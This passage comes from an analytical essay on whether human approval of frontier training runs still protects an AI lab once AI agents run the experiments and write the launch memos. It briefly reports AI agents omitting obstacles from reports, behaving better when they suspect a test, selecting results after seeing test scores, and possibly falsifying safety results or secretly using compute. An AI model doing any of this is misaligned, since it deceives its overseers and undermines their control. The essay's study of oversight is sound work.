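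Small error rates add up, though. If a recipe contains 30 choices and the AI gets each right 99% of the time, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. To keep the chance of any mistake below 0.4%, each choice would need an error rate of about 0.013%, and showing that would take roughly 22,500 decisions of each kind without a mistake. Most single mistakes wouldn't ruin a run, so this is a stricter standard than a lab needs. But the record would still leave out mistakes that appear only when changes interact or when a result fails at larger scale. The final choice, whether the run is worth the money, comes up only once per launch.

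*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence on the smaller decisions. It tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. A model received a research problem and described experiments to a separate coding agent, which ran them on a single H100 chip. Every model used the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each of the eight tasks set the standard.

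The measure was computing efficiency, so a model that needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40 would count as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The efficiency of leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

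These tasks are much more like choosing ablations than approving a frontier run. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes and had little random error. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard. The drop could be chance with so few tasks, and the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, a lab deciding on a frontier run also has no scoring method to consult, and has to work out for itself what a good result would look like.

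The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a run. An agent that rarely repeats experiments could fill a frontier recipe with improvements that were only luck. Requiring repeated runs would be an easy way for a lab to make the agent's smaller decisions more trustworthy.

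### Forecasting results before a run

A successful launch gives a lab one more trial without a failure. Forecasts give the lab more information, because it can measure how far off they were and whether the AI was too confident or not confident enough. If an AI gives ranges with 90% confidence, about 90 of every 100 should contain the result.

Researchers already forecast a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by fitting a formula called a scaling law to smaller runs. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model page from the open research project Marin, reports a forecast that the project registered before its largest run in the series. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less computing than the run. At that ratio, forecasting a $500 million run would cost about $1.7 million.

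However, forecasts from small runs are easy to get wrong. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are very sensitive to their hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. No scaling law was visible with 4 combinations of settings at each model size, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, small errors compounded when they extended the law to larger models. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, shows that standard confidence intervals are too narrow when researchers extend a scaling law beyond their existing runs. An AI that relied on those intervals would be overconfident about the largest runs, which matter most.

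An accurate forecast may also reflect little skill on the AI's part. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave 11 language models the first 20% of real training runs, along with their settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 means repeating the last measurement and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.66 on pretraining and fine-tuning losses. A curve-fitting program with no information about the experiments scored 0.62. The language models had a clearer advantage on the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, scoring 0.43 against the program's 0.13.

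Knowing what an experiment involves can make forecasts of its result much more accurate. In one set of runs, a change in the code took effect only after the part of the run that the forecasters could see. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ranked all 36 pairs of runs that differed in it. Assuming that the current leader would stay ahead was right 46% of the time. The formula for clean records puts the models' error rate below about 8%, but that bound is too low because the pairs came from a single set of related runs and were not independent.

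No method that Zhao and colleagues tried could reliably identify failing runs in advance. Those are the runs a lab most needs to be warned about, and a method can score well on average while missing them. The forecasters also saw the first fifth of each run, which would cost $98 million in computing for a run with Grok 4's estimated cost.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss wouldn't settle whether to launch. Earlier work that Lourie and colleagues cite found that as few as 39% of practical tasks improve predictably with scale. More encouragingly, other research they rely on finds that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss. But a forecast of abilities doesn't cover whether the model will misbehave or whether customers will want it. For a release, an AI could forecast more frequent events, such as how often users will get past the safeguards in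 the first month. Those forecasts would build a record quickly, though mostly about small failures.

### A rocket's self-destruct decision

Other industries have already let software make decisions that people used to make. They did not always leave the rare and dangerous ones until last, as they would have if only the stakes mattered. In US rocketry, software took over one of the most dangerous decisions while people kept many safer ones.

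A rocket that leaves its planned path may have to be destroyed before it can hit a populated area. An officer on the ground used to make that decision. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* reports that the officer had only about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, because the command took time to reach the rocket, and that a mistake could destroy a good rocket. The autonomous flight termination system moves the decision to redundant computers on board, which track the rocket by satellite and motion sensors and destroy it if it breaks programmed rules.

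NASA's *Engineer Manages Certification of Autonomous Flight Termination System Software for Launches* reports that the flight termination software first passed formal tests and was approved by the two main US launch ranges. A commercial company then flew it 13 times in shadow mode before relying on it. NASA (2021) identifies the rocket as SpaceX's Falcon 9. Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos* reports that the system first took charge on a launch in February 2017.

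Thirteen clean flights rule out only error rates above about 21%. The reliability figure in RCC 319, the US range commanders' standard for flight termination systems, is 99.9% with 95% confidence. Showing that through flights alone would have taken about 3,000 clean flights in a row. A flight that stays on course also tests only whether the software would wrongly destroy the rocket, not whether it would destroy one that had gone off course. The shadow flights could reveal problems in fitting the system to a real rocket, but most of the evidence that it worked had to come from elsewhere.

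The system's authority came largely from the simplicity of its software. NASA built the rules from the types that human officers already used, so people had in effect made the decision in advance and the computer only applied it. Engineers could test those rules on the ground against as many simulated failures as they liked. They also took more than eleven years to go from the first test flight, on an aircraft, to a launch with the system in charge. Slides published by UNOOSA, the United Nations space office, date that test flight to September 2005.

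Removing the officer also gained three to five seconds, which allowed rockets a wider safe corridor. Patrick Space Force Base's *45th SW supports SpaceX's CRS-10 launch* describes how the system replaced staff and equipment on the ground, and the military expected to save millions of dollars and launch more often. In terms of the review threshold, the possible loss was enormous, but a human check was expensive, and a person with 2.5 seconds to think was not very good at catching mistakes.

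An AI lab could copy this approach for stopping a run. Staff could write rules for pausing training, test them on recorded incidents, run them in shadow mode and then let them pause training without human approval. OpenAI's September guidelines already call for an automatic pause when nobody responds to a serious alert. The precedent offers much less support for letting an AI launch a run, because people still clear rockets for launch and nobody can write down in advance all the rules for a good training recipe. An AI that used its own judgement would also be far harder to test than a list of rules, and the lab would have replaced it long before eleven years had passed.

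### Trading under hard limits

Stock trading is closer to a lab's everyday experiments. Software places orders in fractions of a second, too fast for people to approve each one, and each order is usually a small part of a firm's business. Firms get thousands of results a day, so they can learn quickly how a program behaves. Since 2011, US rules have required brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits. People set these limits, and the software can trade within them without asking for approval.

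On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened, the eighth server started running an old, defective function. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades and built up unwanted positions worth several billion dollars.

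Knight had people who could intervene. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Staff watched positions on a screen that gave no automatic alerts. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the positions, but had not connected that limit to anything that would stop the orders. At the average pace of the incident, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

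Knight's mistake was a routine software update, much like a change to a lab's data filter, rather than a trading decision that a senior person would have expected to approve. Mandatory approval for large trades would not have covered it because each order was small, but a working limit on the total would have. A lab can likewise cap the total computing that its agents may use without permission, so that thousands of small experiments can't add up to a large one unnoticed. But a cap would do nothing about the leaky filter, which takes almost no computing to run.

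### Approving a chip for manufacture

Chip design is the closest match to a frontier training run. A company finishes only a few major chips a year. After it sends a design to the factory, a step called tape-out, it waits months for the first chips. If it finds a serious error, it may have to pay millions of dollars for a new set of masks, the templates used to print the circuit.

A modern chip has billions of transistors, so engineers handed most of the checking to software long ago. Programs test whether the layout follows the factory's rules, whether it matches the intended circuit, and whether signals will arrive on time. These checks work well because each compares the design with a precise standard. AI also does some of the design work. Google, for example, has used reinforcement learning to arrange blocks on its own AI chips. But people still decide when to tape out, which means sending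 the final design to be manufactured.

They have good reason to, because a chip can pass every check and still not do what its buyers need. The standard itself may be wrong, and no set of simulations covers every way that software might use the chip. Engineers also have to decide which remaining warnings they can accept and whether another month of testing is worth the delay. A 2024 industry survey by Wilson Research Group and the design software company Siemens EDA found that only 14% of projects produced a working chip without having to revise the design and manufacture it again. The approval process clearly misses many problems, but that is a poor reason to let the software approve its own results.

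An AI lab's checks are weaker than a chip company's. The lab has no exact specification of a good language model to compare a training recipe with, and the tests it uses instead can leak into the training data. But a lab can stop a training run after ten days if the early results look wrong, whereas a chip company usually has to wait for the finished chip. A lab might therefore let an AI launch the first stage of a frontier run sooner than chip companies let software approve a tape-out, provided that a person had to approve the rest of the run.

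## What does a sign-off protect against when AI produced the evidence?

The person who approves a frontier run relies largely on a memo that summarizes the evidence. AI may have run the experiments, chosen which results to keep and written the memo, so even a careful reader can approve a bad run if the evidence is wrong.

### From ablation to memo

Labs don't publish their launch memos, so this paragraph describes a typical sequence, not any company's procedure. Researchers or agents test possible changes in ablations, combine the ones that help into one recipe, and try it in an intermediate run. Next they fit a curve to the results and extend it to forecast how good the frontier model will be. Somebody writes this up, and a person approves the launch, rejects it or asks for more work.

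AI can now do much of every step except the last. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced papers. People helped only with logistics, such as supplying passwords, until the papers were complete. Nine of the 11 people surveyed had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

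| Step | What AI can do now | What the approver sees | What usually drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablations | Design, run and score them | A list of adopted changes | Rejected changes and unrepeated results |
| Intermediate run | Set it up, watch it and fix many faults | A few curves and scores | Restarts and improvised repairs |
| Forecast | Fit the curve and extend it | A number, perhaps with a range | Other curves that fit about as well |
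| Memo | Write all of it | The memo | Whatever the writer left out |
| Approval | Advise | | |

The agents in those two projects also reviewed their own papers, but didn't always find the same faults as human experts. One expert objected that the training data was small and that the paper barely justified its size. The agents instead objected that one of that paper's findings was close to true by definition. Both criticisms may be fair, but an approver who had only the agents' review would not have known about the expert's objection to the data.

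### A hundred changes in one recipe

Suppose a recipe contains 100 changes, and each has a 3% chance of failing at full scale even though it passed its ablation. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 changes hold is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the lab should expect around three to fail. Many failures would reduce efficiency only slightly, but one might ruin the run.

Now suppose exactly three changes are bad, and the approver picks ten at random to examine closely. The chance that the ten include at least one of the three is

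1 − (90 × 89 × 88) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 27%

To raise the chance of finding at least one bad change to 90%, the approver would have to examine 54 of the 100 changes and recognise every bad one they saw. If they recognise only half of the bad changes they see, examining ten gives a 14% chance of finding one.

If one agent ran every ablation with the same script, the errors are correlated. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the script is broken and all 100 results are worthless. The expected number of bad changes is still three, but there are usually none and occasionally 100. An approver can discover the problem with all 100 results by reading one report closely enough to spot the broken script.

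An intermediate run of the complete recipe is a much better test for scattered faults, because it includes all 100 changes. If each of the three bad changes has a 60% chance of doing visible harm at that scale, there is a 94% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.4³). The run also shows how the changes work together, which the separate ablations can't. Its result doesn't depend on whether anyone described those ablations accurately.

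A disappointing run doesn't show which change caused the problem. The lab could remove half the changes, train again, and keep halving the set that might contain the bad one. Isolating one bad change among 100 would take about seven more runs. At $1 million each, those runs would be cheap compared with a $500 million frontier run, but at two weeks each they would take more than three months. Finding three bad changes would take longer. A lab in a hurry might instead drop the changes it cares about least and try again.

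A successful intermediate run can fail to reveal problems that appear only in larger models or later in training. It can also fail to reveal a fault that affects the measurement, such as the leaky data filter, which would inflate the run's score. If the lab skips the later stages of training, the run will also reveal little about how the finished model behaves as an agent.

### When a sound experiment misleads

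A small experiment can give an answer that is right for small models but wrong for large ones. For example, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. They trained both at a range of small sizes and measured how much computing each needed to reach the same loss.

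The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, an easy target, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4, a harder one. According to the curves Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the transformer used nearly thirty times more computing for the harder target than for the easier one. A lab that compared them only at the easier target would have measured the transformer's advantage correctly at that scale, but its figure would have been about a quarter of the advantage at the larger scale.

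The fitted curves have the form

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computing used, A is a constant, and 1.9 is an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on that text. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as computing grows. If two designs have the same α, the better one keeps the same proportional advantage at every scale. But α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

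Most of the other changes in the study had little effect on α. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four later improvements to the transformer, it fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. The gain from a typical ablation may therefore carry over fairly well to larger models. However, an ablation at one size can't show whether a change is typical, so an approver could ask for the most important changes to be tested at two or three sizes.

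The four improvements also achieved less together than their separate gains implied. Multiplying those gains predicts that the newer transformer would be 3.43 times as efficient as the older one, but the actual figure was 1.33 on the fitted curves, or 2.7 on individual training runs. A memo that multiplied the gains from ablations would therefore overestimate the total, and an intermediate run would fall short of that estimate even if nothing was wrong with any of the changes.

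Small models have also misled researchers about how to plan large runs. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to use most of any extra computing for a larger model and relatively little for more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the model and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Later studies traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan and colleagues had studied. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that in a run of 2 × 10²³ operations, following the 2020 advice would take nearly ten times as much computing to get the same result. If a launch memo had followed that advice in 2021, an approver who checked it against the leading published research would have seen no problem.

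The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues were themselves tiny, with no model above 29 million parameters, and their estimates for large models are very uncertain. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, their estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The range around a forecast like this can matter more to an approver than the forecast itself. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* nevertheless treats the paper as good evidence that improvements of this kind are very important.

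Choosing the best results from many experiments can also lead a lab to adopt changes that do nothing, even if nobody makes a mistake or hides a result. Suppose agents test 1,000 useless changes and 100 useful ones. If 5% of the useless changes and 80% of the useful ones pass the test, the lab adopts 50 useless changes and 80 useful ones. More than a third of the changes it adopts then do nothing.

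Software can make this worse. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems that carry out research and write papers without human help. Both systems could see the final test scores when choosing which experiments to report, and they favoured experiments that scored well even if other results were weak. A test used this way no longer gives an independent measure of quality. Both systems are old now, but a lab could easily make the same mistake with newer agents.

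### How well people catch errors in AI's work

The best controlled experiments come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

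Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). This difference is averaged over all six cases, so if it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

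Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. A manager whose agents have produced a long series of good memos is in a similar position to a radiologist after the first ten mammograms.

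Whether reviewers correct an error also depends on how much work the correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Rejecting a launch memo can mean weeks of extra work for hundreds of people.

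*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) is closer to what happens in a lab. Participants worked with a coding agent on tasks where the agent's code ran normally but contained a hidden defect. In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but handled refunds wrongly. Anyone who tested a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance. To succeed, participants had to run a test that exposed the defect, notice the wrong answer, fix the code and check the fix.

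The researchers traced 71 attempts at such tasks. In 40 of them, participants considered risks related to the task's requirements, but some of their checks had little to do with the defect. Some participants produced evidence that revealed the defect but did not correct it. Participants did better in the second round of the study, so people may be able to learn this kind of checking.

None of these experiments closely resembles a launch review. A lab can give several senior people weeks to examine a proposal, and someone may write a dissenting report. With $500 million at stake, the reviewers will probably be more careful than volunteers checking labels. But the experimenters knew the right answers and their participants could often have worked them out, whereas nobody at a launch meeting knows how the frontier run will turn out.

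Mistakes in AI-written research may also be hard for people to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to human judges, so it tends to remove the mistakes judges notice and leave the ones they miss. AI-written research could therefore contain more errors than human research that passed the same human review. The paper argues for this effect but doesn't measure it, and the argument applies less to work that a computer can check.

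### Errors in the record

Reviewers can do better if they read the code and logs behind a memo. Luo and colleagues asked an AI model to judge whether research by automated systems contained certain flaws, such as choosing results after seeing the test scores. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When it could also read the code and logs, it was right 74% of the time. The experiment didn't test human reviewers, but a person given only the paper would have lacked the same information.

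Few approvers have time to read the code and logs themselves. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the code and found problems in it. One said that a human reviewer would not have looked at the raw code, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data was basically wrong. Another scientist used Claude Code to check the AI's criticism. A lab could end up working the same way, with one AI writing the evidence, another finding a fault and a third checking for the approver whether the fault is real.

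Using several different AI reviewers helps because they miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, and a lab that pooled the reviews might have to investigate many of them.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is a serious weakness for launch reviews, because recent models sometimes fail to mention obstacles they met in their work and often suspect that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a safety report can describe the test results accurately and still mislead reviewers about how the model will behave in use.

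A lab can make omissions easier to see by deciding in advance what every memo must contain. If each memo must list failed changes, restarted runs and unfinished tests, an approver can notice an empty entry. Software can fill in some entries directly from the cluster's records, so that the list of runs doesn't depend on what an agent reports.

True numbers can also mislead. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes invented results from results that an agent obtained but reported for the wrong experiment, measure or run. Searching the logs for the number would expose an invented result but not a misplaced one, because the misplaced number is in the logs. The reviewer therefore has to trace each important figure back to the run that produced it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes audit agents that are meant to help people with this kind of checking. They are attached to a paper, its code and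 saved states of the research system.

A memo that contains no warnings is weak evidence that an AI agent's work is sound. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real developers' sessions with coding agents, found that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that people typically catch errors only when they actively inspect the output.

### What an approver can do without trusting the memo

A sign-off can still be useful even if the approver can't judge the evidence. If the cluster's software won't start a large run without approval, an agent can't launch one on its own. Nor can it avoid attention by splitting the run into smaller jobs, as long as the software adds up the smaller jobs. The approver can also authorise only the first ten days of the run.

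The approver can demand a test that doesn't depend on the people or agents who made the recipe. For example, another team could write new questions after the recipe is final and give them to the model from the intermediate run. The leaky filter can't have let those answers into the training data, so a large gap between the old and new scores would reveal the problem. Even a $1 million test is worth the money if it has more than a 0.2% chance of preventing a $500 million mistake.

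An approver may also have reasons to stop a run that would not appear in a memo about the recipe. The company may need the chips for something else, or its security team may have just found a break-in. OpenAI stopped many of its runs in July after its agents attacked other companies, not because of a mistake in a training recipe. An executive can make this kind of decision well without understanding the new attention mechanism.

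Finally, a sign-off makes somebody responsible. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for their decisions. A sign-off may have less effect if the person has no time to check anything or faces no consequences for being wrong. Measuring whether an approval was more than a formality is a separate problem.

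A spending limit works whether or not the person who sets it understands the recipe, so Bodkin and colleagues go too far when they call approval without comprehension meaningless. Their claim is much closer to the truth for faults inside the recipe, because an approver who doesn't understand how the agents chose the 100 changes can limit the damage from a bad one but is unlikely to find it.

### What the people in charge should understand

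In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear what would make such approval meaningful. Its recommendations came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, government and other organisations.

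Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models and show that the models are safe, even when AI does most of this work. These details include the training process, the design of the protections and the experiments that measure risk. Developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust that AI. Clymer and colleagues worry that an agent with goals of its own could falsify safety results or plant faults in the code, and that an AI reviewer could help conceal this.

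They also want tools that detect agents using large amounts of computing without permission, for instance to train an unapproved model. Unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy, the tools should work even if the agents try to defeat them. A sign-off depends on such tools because requiring approval for large runs does little if nobody notices an unapproved one.

Labs should have both measures in place by the time AI automates most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that point as when a lab would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. If AI multiplies output by u, a lab that gives it up loses 1 − 1/u of that output. Laying off half the staff loses at most about half, so the lab reaches the threshold by the time u rises to about 2. Research staff at Anthropic put u at about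 4 in the March poll, so unless they overestimated it by more than a factor of two, their teams had already passed the threshold.

The recommendation concerns safety, not whether a frontier run is worth the money. It also has no test for "thoroughly understand". The comprehension audit proposed by Bodkin and colleagues would supply one. Independent experts choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it. Those people may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer. At least one of them must be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the decisions behind it. They don't have to explain the model's behavior beyond what the field already knows.

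If the team fails the audit, the lab must pause development of that work and any release that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures can cost a department its authority to release anything. Auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If people can't explain a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they can't explain 5% of it, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. At 90 minutes per meeting, 17 audits would take about 25 hours for each person who attended them all, plus the auditors' preparation time.

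Such audits would address a change in how researchers work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. Comments are an imperfect measure of review, because a person can read code carefully and have nothing to add. Open-source projects may also differ from the labs.

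An audit can establish that people understand the evidence, but not that the evidence is right. The result of the April experiment at Anthropic did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, but a person could have understood every step and still expected it to. Researchers who followed the 2020 advice on model size could have explained their reasoning very well, and would probably have passed an audit.

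## How much would a remaining sign-off slow an automated lab?

Comprehension audits, independent tests and dissenting reports all take time. A few days of review make little difference to a lab's pace when people do most of the research, but they matter more once AI does everything else quickly.

### Ten days in a 180-day cycle

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes how the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits the speed of the whole. If that part takes a fraction f of the original time, and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

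speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

Suppose a lab takes 180 days to get from one leading model to the next, and ten of those days go to human approvals of the training run, internal deployment and release. These figures are illustrative, since labs don't publish how long their approvals take. If AI doubles the speed of the other 170 days of work, the cycle falls to 95 days. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, the cycle falls to 27 days, and approvals take up 37% of it. As long as approvals take ten days, the cycle can't be shorter than that, so the lab can't become more than 18 times as fast.

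| Speed of everything else | Length of the cycle | Approvals' share of it | Gain in speed from dropping approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 180 days | 6% | 6% |
| 2 times | 95 days | 11% | 12% |
| 10 times | 27 days | 37% | 59% |
| 50 times | 13.4 days | 75% | 294% |

The approvals take ten days in every row, but a lab gains far more from dropping them once the rest of its work is fast.

The table assumes that AI speeds up everything except approvals. A frontier training run may not get much faster, because its length depends mainly on chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* treats two things as the main obstacles to runaway progress, the months needed to train each new generation and the fixed amount of computing available for experiments. If training takes 90 of the 180 days and stays that long, making the 80 days of research ten times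 as fast gives a cycle of 108 days, and the 10 days of approvals are only 9% of it. Forethought thinks better algorithms could progressively shorten training runs, which would make approvals a larger share again.

### Overlapping work and idle chips

Some approvals can happen alongside other work. Suppose eight of the ten days of review take place during 20 days of final testing, so only two days lengthen the cycle. If AI then cuts the testing to two days, six of those eight days of review no longer overlap with it. The cycle then takes 25 days, barely less than the 27 days it would take with no overlap. A lab that speeds up its research therefore has to keep finding other work to do during reviews.

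Waiting for approval to release a model may not slow research at all. Once a lab's own staff and agents can use the model, they can start building its successor while executives decide whether to offer it to the public. The delay costs the lab revenue. Waiting for approval to deploy the model internally could slow research, because building the successor may depend on the new model's help.

Waiting for a sign-off costs much more if the chips sit idle. In the earlier cost example, reviewing a frontier run saved money only if the AI got more than 0.4% of launches wrong. One idle day raised that threshold to 2.4%, and ten would raise it to almost 20%. The lab would then save money by dropping the review even if its AI still got one launch in six wrong. But a lab can usually give the chips other work, as OpenAI mostly did when it restricted Astra in August.

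The delay also depends on whether a faster lab makes large decisions more often or makes larger ones. If each 27-day cycle included ten days of approvals, a lab would spend about 135 days a year on approvals, up from 20. But with the same chips and money, it couldn't do 13 training runs a year of the size it used to do twice a year. It might train smaller models more often, or keep launching two frontier runs a year and put several times as much new research into each.

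If the lab launches only two runs a year, approvals take 20 days in total. Each decision then covers a bigger jump in abilities, so the stakes are higher and the threshold for review is lower. A lab that launches many smaller runs has less reason to require review, because each decision matters less and the total wait is longer.

### How much faster Anthropic has become

The best evidence of how far AI has already sped up a lab comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data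 analysis.

The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be understated, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

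METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. If the contributions add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase that brings Anthropic to 1.9 times its earlier pace, and without AI it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain the change. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although researchers reported signs that this could come soon.

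The figures concern well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are increasingly close to the maximum scores on its benchmarks. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Of METR's findings, this one matters most for sign-offs, but outsiders can't examine the evidence for it because Anthropic redacted the details of bottlenecks and forecasts, along with estimates of algorithmic progress and several key intermediate measures. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The public findings don't include how many days Anthropic spends on approvals, or whether METR looked at that time.

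Anthropic's public account in August gave a more modest estimate of the acceleration, at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

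At least one lab has therefore probably come close to doubling its pace while senior people still approved its releases. That fits the second row of the 180-day table, where approvals slow the lab only slightly. It is not evidence about the rows below, which no lab has reached.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers may have sped up much more than the lab as a whole. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated their speed from one figure, Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend a fraction β of their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest version of Kwa's model gives

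researcher uplift = (growth in code)^β

If researchers spend half their time on code, the uplift is the square root of eight, or 2.83, so AI helps as much as making every researcher that many times faster at everything. The uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

Another version of the model lets AI speed up low-stakes coding more than high-stakes coding. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two, low-stakes coding becomes about 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding only 2.8 times, for an overall uplift of 2.5. One would expect this pattern if people kept checking high-stakes code closely, but Kwa assumed the relationship between the two speeds and did not measure it.

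Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought no single measure could settle the matter so early. Rush suggested that if AI writes 1.5 times as much code for the same job and much of the rest has very little value, the real growth may be nearer 2.5 times than eight. The same formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. Kwa accepts that wordy code, barely useful code and researchers who code for fun could inflate the result, but doubts that correcting for them would bring the uplift below two.

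If researchers' work other than coding had taken half their time and were a strict bottleneck, useful code could at most double. Since code grew eightfold, either researchers found productive ways around the bottleneck or they wrote a lot of code that did little for research. In the first case, Amdahl's law would be too pessimistic about labs.

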